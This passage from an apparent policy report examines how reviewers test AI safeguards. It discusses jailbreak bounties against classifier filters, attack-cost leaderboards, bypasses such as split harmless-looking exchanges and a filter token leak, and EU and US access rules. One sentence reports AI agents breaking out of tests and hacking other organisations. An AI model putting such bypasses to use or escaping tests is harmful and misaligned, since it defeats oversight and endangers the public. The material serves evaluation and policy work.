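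Malicious fine-tuning can justify a release only while the strongest version of the model an attacker could make is still below the danger level. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level. They say continuing to release weights safely will then probably require new approaches, such as methods like TAR that stop users from training a model for certain tasks. A developer who relied on such a method would again have to show that the safeguard lasts.

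## A closed model attacked only through its inputs

OpenAI had to plan for attackers who could retrain gpt-oss because it was about to release the weights. Most people who want to misuse a closed model can only send it inputs and read the replies. A reviewer with query access can do everything these attackers can, and can bring more time, more skill and better tools. If good testers spend months trying to get dangerous help from the system and fail, they have tested the real threat, and a description of the model's pretraining would seem to add little.

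### Testing the system that people use

Cen and Alur (2024) make the general case for query tests in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the starting weights and settings, and so can the same training procedure. An auditor who studies only the data or the procedure can't be sure how the finished model behaves, whereas a reply to a query comes from the model itself. They compare query access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to also inspecting every part.

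Query tests also work the same way for any model design. A regulator can put several companies' models through one standard test and repeat it after an update, even if a company has changed how it trains its models. The tests expose few trade secrets, and they don't require a company to disclose its training procedure, which is arguably its most valuable intellectual property.

Cen and Alur consider query access a minimum that is sometimes not enough. A reviewer can't use it to learn what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, but doesn't need to know either just to judge whether attackers will get through. A more serious problem for safeguards appears in one of their examples, a rule that a system's worst output over some set of inputs must stay below a limit. No sample of replies can prove that a system meets this rule, just as five fine-tuning attacks couldn't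 prove that a model's score would stay below 40%.

With a closed model, though, the worst case matters less. A bypass almost certainly exists, but the attacker has to find it, and the developer can monitor and interrupt the search. A reviewer can therefore use repeated testing to estimate how much effort the search takes.

### Thousands of hours of attempts on one filter

The best-documented example is a filter that Anthropic built for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One screened the user's input, and the other read the reply as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. The researchers made both by fine-tuning language models on examples that another model had written from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

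They then invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. Testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a version of Claude without safeguards. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and none of their 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

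In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the filter aimed at chemical weapons to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. The filter held for five days. Four people then got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a clear universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told them which answers counted and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week. Even so, a reviewer who had taken the first bounty as proof that attackers couldn't find a universal jailbreak would have been wrong about a closely related system.

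In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later tests. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of the target questions in enough detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
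| One filter reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. It withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, added 3.5% as much computation as the oldest system, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That is a large practical improvement, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found between three and four, so the difference could be partly luck. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

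The zero for the third system calls for even more caution. No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, but expert testers working outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools, so the bounty result reflected the participants' skill as well as the filter's strength.

One incident from the first bounty supports query testing particularly well. A report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a reply. A reviewer could have studied the weights and training records without finding this error, because it was in the software that connected the filter to the user.

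### Time and money needed to get through

UK AISI also measures safeguards by how much effort it takes to break them. In December 2025, its red-team leader, Xander Davies, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months (Davies, 2025). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference, which fits those times. The institute still broke every system it tested. The effort also varied by subject, from about five hours for biological misuse to ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, so a reviewer can't assume that an advanced model has good safeguards.

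Later tests support this. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In February 2026, UK AISI had introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such techniques spread, hours of expert work will become a poor measure of the effort an attack requires.

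FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures those costs in dollars. In July 2026, it ran the same automated attacks on four companies' models and estimated what an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak. It counts an attack as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000. It could find this gap of more than a hundredfold without knowing how any of the models was trained.

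FAR.AI warns that a good result does not certify that a model is safe. Its figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The automatic grader also made mistakes. In a check described in the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it missed 21 of 85 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had judged harmful. The sample contained no harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the check couldn't measure how often the grader would miss one from those models. A reviewer who relies on a low count of successful attacks should therefore read some of the answers from attacks graded as failures.

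### From hours of testing to a limit on misuse

These measurements become more useful as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is acceptable. UK AISI published an example for misuse safeguards in May 2025. The argument can combine how much effort it takes to find a bypass with how quickly the developer detects attackers and repairs flaws.

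Cen and Alur explain why an auditor's starting presumption matters. If the auditor presumes that a system complies with a rule, failing to break the system gives no reason to drop that presumption but doesn't confirm it, and the developer gains by disclosing as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that the system doesn't comply, the developer has to supply enough evidence to change the auditor's mind. A safety case also puts this burden on the developer.

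When testers find no bypass, the developer still can't treat the necessary effort as unlimited. If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is

$$e^{-\lambda T},$$

which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*T*. For the 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's production version, that is one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. A cautious safety case would assume that rate for attackers as skilled as the testers, and a higher one for better attackers.

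Now take an invented model that skilled testers can break in 100 hours on average, so that λ is 0.01 per hour. Suppose 200 people a year want its help with a weapon, and each will spend up to 20 hours looking for a bypass. The developer bans people who keep setting off the filter, after an average of five hours of attempts, which is a rate μ of 0.2 per hour. The chance that a person finds a bypass within *t* hours, before a ban, is

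$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\left(1-e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}\right).$$

Without bans, 18% of the 200 people would succeed, or about 36 a year. With bans, 4.7% would, or about nine a year. If building the weapon would take weeks of questions, and the developer finds and closes 90% of working bypasses in that time, about one person a year would get all the help they wanted. The developer then has to argue that one is few enough, perhaps because most people with complete instructions would still fail to build the weapon.

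This calculation uses no facts about how the developer trained the model, but some of its inputs are uncertain. If a good attacker needs only 25 hours, the result rises from one person a year to about three. If banned users can easily open new accounts, the result moves back towards the figure without bans. The largest change comes if someone posts a working bypass online, because all 200 people can then use it at once, and the 90% repair rate leaves 20 who get everything they wanted. The limit on misuse then depends almost entirely on how fast the developer repairs the bypass, rather than on how hard it was to find.

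Claude Fable 5 provides a real example of detection and repair. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon then found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, but the repair also made the filter block harmless coding requests more often.

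The case also shows why counting bypasses isn't enough. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, so this bypass gave attackers little new. The company has since proposed rating each jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Rating the added capability requires comparing the model with others, but not knowing how any of them was trained.

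### Telling testers how the defence works

A reviewer may need a description of how a filter works even though a query-only attacker usually doesn't have one. Attackers have longer to learn, and the description can make up for some of the difference. Sharma and colleagues described their system's architecture to everyone in the bounty and, for most of the programme, told testers which of their answers had passed before letting them try again. There was no comparison group without this help, so the bounty can't show how much faster it made the testers.

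Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) designed attacks for twelve published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero. They also searched harder for successful attacks than the original testers had, so the result doesn't show how much knowing the designs helped. It is consistent with earlier findings that defences for image classifiers failed under adaptive tests.

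In Anthropic's older filter system, one classifier read only the input and the other only the output. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks in which each half of an exchange looked harmless on its own, and responded by building a classifier that reads both together. A tester who had been told that the two classifiers worked separately would have had good reason to try such attacks first.

It also helps to know which attacks the filter was trained on. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempted jailbreaks whose methods were missing from the classifiers' training examples, and an improved version of the system blocked over 95% of them. A reviewer who didn't know those examples might mainly test similar attacks and overestimate the filter, just as TAR looked stronger against attacks like the ones its developers had simulated. The useful information here is about the filter's training,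 not the training of the model it guards.

A reviewer also needs access to the model without its safeguards, because some bypasses make the model's answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks using a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. Someone who sees only the guarded system can't tell whether the attack or the model's own limits caused a poor answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers in biology and cybersecurity received models both with and without safeguards. This access solves the problem without disclosing any training data.

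### When the result stops applying

Query tests are sufficient only if attackers have no more than query access. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bounty to see which parts of the system had stopped them. The prompts worked 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, 14% on one with ordinary refusal training, 2% once the researchers added the input filter, and 0.5% with both filters. Testers had written these prompts to get past the filters, so they aren't a fair test of refusals. Still, nearly all the protection in this comparison came from the filters, which a thief would not need to run. Judging the closed system therefore requires either evidence that the weights are secure or a separate test of what the model can do without the filters.

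Fine-tuning by customers is a less obvious exception. The filters would still screen each exchange, but the reviewer would not have tested the model behind them, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Fine-tuning might also weaken the filters. The first stage of Anthropic's production version is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, and fine-tuning changes those activations. Cunningham and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model. A reviewer would have to test some fine-tuned versions or exclude customers who can fine-tune from the verdict.

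Ordinary updates can also make a result out of date. Nine days after FAR.AI published its results for Fable 5, Anthropic changed the model's biology filter to interrupt fewer harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the change cut the number of biology queries handed to a less capable model by about 85%. The new filter may be just as hard to get past, but the July test can't establish that. Query tests are easy to repeat, and a reviewer who is told of each change can rerun the attacks that came closest to succeeding. Searching for new attacks takes longer, and a small change to a filter may open a gap that no old attack would reveal.

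### Which facts about a filter to disclose

To judge a filter, a reviewer needs to know what the developer means it to block. Anthropic has published this information for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, dividing requests into four groups that range from malware development to routine debugging. The filter blocks some low-risk requests as a safety margin, so a bypass that gets only those requests through is much less serious than one that produces malware. A tester without this information could mistake an answer that Anthropic meant to allow for a failure of the filter.

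The reviewer also needs to know which parts of an exchange the filter reads, what happens when it flags something, how often it flags harmless requests, and which customers can use the model without it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model released with two levels of safeguards, so a reviewer can't assume that a good result for Fable applies to Mythos, whose safety depends more on who gets access.

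A tester who can only query the model learns little about detection and repair, on which the invented safety case relied heavily. Anthropic's public demonstration deliberately left out rapid repair, so it provided no evidence of how well that would work. A reviewer would need the developer's records of past incidents, showing when it noticed, confirmed and closed each bypass. The developer could also let testers attack from accounts that its monitoring staff can't distinguish from ordinary ones, and time the response.

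These facts reveal very little about how to build the model. Fable and Mythos show that a company can change the safeguards without changing the model, and a list of forbidden requests contains nothing about pretraining. There are small exceptions. Anyone who held a probe that reads every layer could learn something about the model's size, because the probe has one weight for each activation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations, it would have about 188,000 weights. A description of what a filter blocks may also hint at what its developer thinks the model can do.

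The better reason for secrecy is that the details could help attackers. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to protect the system. This is a reason to share such details with a reviewer in confidence instead of publishing them, and it applies much less to incident records and false-alarm rates than to the filter's training examples.

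## What European law requires developers to show

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission's AI Office a legal claim to information about how a model was trained. Private evaluators have no such claim, so a company can decline to tell them how it trained a model or its filters.

### The file a developer must keep

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes the large language models behind commercial chatbots. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires their developers to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, which include the training methods, the "key design choices" with the reasons and assumptions behind them, the computing power used, the type and origin of the data, and how the developer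 cleaned and filtered it. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, the documentation must also include test results and, where applicable, detailed descriptions of adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning.

This list covers much of what a safeguard reviewer needs. A developer that had used TAR would have to describe the method and its assumptions, which should include the attacks it simulated. The list is less helpful for a data filter, because it mentions filtering but not the share of dangerous documents the filter caught, its threshold, or the training stages it covered. A short description could fit either a strict filter or a lax one. Annex XI also requires only as much information as suits a model's size and risk. The Office can ask for more under Article 91, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that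 developers who give incomplete or misleading answers face fines.

Other people are entitled to much less. Developers must give companies that build products on a model enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits, but can protect their own trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training content, which doesn't have to explain how well a filter worked.

The Act also exempts many open-weight models from keeping the file. If a developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, the documentation duty applies only if the model has systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 7.6 billion seconds. At 400 trillion calculations a second, a typical rate for those processors, that makes

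$$7.6 \times 10^{9} \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 3 \times 10^{24},$$

which is less than a third of the threshold. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, but otherwise the exemption probably covers gpt-oss. Publishing the weights lets anyone attack a model, so the exemption makes sense if weights are all a reviewer needs. It makes less sense for a claim about a data filter, which a reviewer can't fully check from the weights.

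### The power to test a model

*Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the developer has not supplied enough information to judge whether it is complying with the Act, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

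Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), such a request may cover the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging so that the developer can't watch what the evaluators try. With this access, the Office could repeat any of the fine-tuning attacks that researchers have run on open models.

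The regulation does not mention training data. Its list is open-ended, and employee-level access might include the datasets. But the power concerns access to "the model", so a developer could dispute a demand to search its pretraining text. The Office would need that text to replay part of a training run, as Choi and colleagues proposed. Without it, the Office could read a description of the filter and attack the finished model, but could not confirm that the description was true.

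Officials must keep whatever they obtain under these powers confidential, including trade secrets. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and it can dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets. If the Commission relies on one company's documents to accuse another, the accused company's employees see only redacted versions. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the accused company has named in advance can normally read the originals, but they cannot pass on the contents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

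### Enforcement since August 2026

The documentation duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's availability and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left Articles 53 and 92 unchanged.

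Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers with systemic-risk models. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

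The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions in October, after AI agents at both companies had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Some of the questions were about external evaluation. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission later asked how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

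Citing a Bloomberg story, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. But a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. There is no public sign that the Office has used Article 92 to obtain a model's weights or has tested whether a safeguard would survive fine-tuning.

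The October cases have also exposed doubt about how early the Office can act. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers question whether the Act covers incidents during tests. This matters most for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone. In urgent cases the Commission can block a release if it finds on initial review that the developer has broken the rules. But to do so, it would have to learn about a weak safeguard while the developer was still working on the model, when the research exemption is most likely to apply.

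### What counts as "appropriate" access

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. For models with systemic risk, the Code calls for independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers who sign the Code must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

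According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators who monitor a model after its release should be able to use the version with the fewest safeguards. Tests must examine whether someone could circumvent the safeguards. Evaluation teams should also receive training data and past test results, but only where these suit the risk and the method.

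The Code doesn't specify which evaluations require fine-tuning, weights or training data. Access can be appropriate because it matches "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but the Code doesn't tie these standards to particular kinds of access. Best practice means roughly what developers already accept, so if most of them only let outsiders query their models, query access becomes the standard. The AI Office is still working on what access evaluators placed inside companies should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026 for a workshop in January, invites views on whether these evaluators should get access to training data and advance notice of new training methods.

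### Three proposed levels

Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap with three access levels, which they match to the Code's three standards. Each level adds to the one before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, including to versions without refusals or filters and to checkpoints from training | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; probabilities of output tokens | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss |
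| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; subjects of safety training | Nothing more | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and error rates of filters on inputs and outputs | Nothing more | Thresholds of those filters; data used for safety training |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

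At level 1, an evaluator could estimate how much effort it takes to get past a closed model's filters and what the model can do without them. The evaluator could not measure durability, but might find warning signs in the checkpoints. Lee and colleagues' two student models gave almost the same answers after training, but one had started as a model that knew Korean. An evaluator who could query both starting points would have seen which student was more likely to regain the language.

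Level 2 lets an evaluator attack the weights, at least through the developer's own fine-tuning service. This would have been enough to show that many of the defences in earlier experiments fail, but it would not allow every attack possible with a copy of the weights. For example, Rosati and colleagues' method for defeating SpecDef involves enlarging the model, which a fine-tuning service would not normally permit. If the safeguard resisted every attack the evaluator tried, the evaluator could report that result but would have little basis for predicting whether it would resist a longer attack or one with better data.

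With level 3 access, an evaluator could tailor attacks to the training method and judge the developer's reasons for expecting untried attacks to fail. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer's account of the training.

Level 2 adds no facts about training data beyond those in level 1, even though Charnock and colleagues describe it as offering "substantial information" and their general scheme puts an estimate of how much dual-use text got past the data filter under substantial disclosure. They based level 2 on existing practice, and found no frontier company that had disclosed more than level 1 requires. An evaluator would therefore need level 3 to learn how much the filter missed, and that level also includes a far more sensitive description of the whole data pipeline. Since Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, a developer could offer the filter's error rates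 along with level 2 access to the model.

They also suggest choosing a level mainly by how much more capable a new model is, with level 1 for minor updates and level 3 for the largest advances. That makes sense for tests of dangerous capabilities, which are their subject. But a safeguard's durability depends more on what attackers will be able to do to the model. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Charnock and colleagues cite, suits safeguards better because it recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune any model that its users can fine-tune.

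### Trade secrets and thin access

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. If an evaluator finds ways around a filter, those findings would help attackers if they leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another. Even the probabilities of output tokens can reveal details of a model's architecture. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) favour deeper access, but in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* they warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but considered this unfeasible at the time.

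Companies can manage many of these risks. They can keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators run approved operations on them, issue temporary accounts, and show documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 clearly achievable, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work. Training secrets are harder to protect because an evaluator can't unlearn a method after reading it. That is a good reason to share the specific facts needed to judge a safeguard rather than the whole method.

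Evaluators complain that they usually get too little access to reach a firm conclusion. Tlaie and Farrell compare testing a model by querying it to doing biology without a microscope. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week, compared with the 20 working days in the Code. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, the company confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but such confirmation doesn't let an evaluator check the internal tests for mistakes.

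European law therefore splits the evidence between two groups. The AI Office can see how a developer trained its model and can demand the weights, but it has only begun building the capacity to test models. Private evaluators have more practice at attacking models, but they see only what developers choose to show them. Suppose the Office read in a developer's file that the developer's filter had missed a third of the relevant virology papers. An experienced evaluator could use that fact to design a much better attack, but the Office could not simply pass it on.

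The Commission can let evaluators see the evidence by appointing them as its own experts, bound by a duty of secrecy. But when it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This sensibly guards against conflicts of interest, but it counts against the evaluators who know the leading models best. Other EU laws give private auditors more access to companies. Tlaie and Farrell point out that auditors of the largest online platforms can see source code and all the data relevant to the audit.

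The public would have to take the Office's verdict largely on trust because the evidence behind it would often be secret. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups and researchers argue that even the Office takes too much on trust. The Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the signatories call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. One of the groups is Pour Demain, where Farrell works and with which Tlaie has been affiliated, so the calls for deeper scrutiny in the letter and the two papers on access are not fully independent of one another.

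### California and New York

American state laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to check whether their safeguards work. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

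New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027 with amendments that bring it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither state requires developers to keep a training file like the one in Annex XI or to let outside evaluators test their safeguards.

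## Outside reviewers inside frontier companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began admitting outside evaluators. Some now work in the companies' offices and can see unreleased models and training records. They can't publish everything they learn, and evidence about how a company trains its models is among the hardest to publish.

### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that is relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, including information about training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore study this information in private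 and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

According to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026), the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These example categories don't include a filter's error rates or the attacks a developer simulated, which a report on a safeguard would most need.

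In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares the main terms with METR's at Anthropic.

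| Reviewer | What the reviewer can see | What the company can keep out of a report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Material in set categories, including model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems | Confidential information; staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
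| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected alignment tests, transcripts from training and testing, safety-case documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about internal-only models |

Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

The assessors have some protection against misleading redactions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. It will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body besides the company's management will see them.

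Even so, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) make the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

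Conversations with staff could matter a good deal to a safeguard reviewer. A document may give a filter's final threshold, while an engineer may remember that nobody ran the filter on the last batch of scientific papers. Unless the engineer mentions this, the reviewer might never ask for the relevant record.

Outside reviewers also need staff to feel able to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. It said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reports being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR. OpenAI says the firings were not about safety concerns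 or speaking out.

The programmes' announced subjects are a larger limitation for judging safeguards against misuse. METR, Apollo and Transluce are mainly studying whether OpenAI's models act against the company's wishes and whether the company's tests and monitors would detect it. None of the four programmes was announced as a study of whether refusals or a data filter would survive an attacker's fine-tuning. OpenAI is giving Apollo checkpoints and training data that would be very useful for such a study, but for a different purpose.

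OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that this was one of seven principles the company set out in September. A delay makes sense for a flaw in a closed model's filter, which the company can repair. For an open-weight model, a delay helps only before release.

### The White House deadline

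Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November programme as meeting its commitments under the accord.

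Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That description would fit both METR's team at Anthropic and an auditor who checks that a company followed its own procedures and never opens a training record. It doesn't specify what an auditor may see of a model's training, who approves the report or what the company may redact. Those terms matter more to a safeguard reviewer than whether the company has an auditor.

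### Evidence that METR could not publish

In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment is the clearest example so far of the conflict between proving a claim and protecting a company's methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

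That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers therefore have good reason to want the evidence behind it, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described for METR's embedded team. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

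METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might interpret this evidence differently, but they can't see it.

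In a second example, an accurate public summary left out something important. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR had the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

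The same thing could happen with a safeguard. Suppose a developer has promised that no permitted attack will raise its model's WMDP-Bio score above 40%, and its strongest test attack reaches 39%. The developer could truthfully report that all attacks stayed below the threshold, but a reviewer who saw the 39% score would want to run that attack again for longer.

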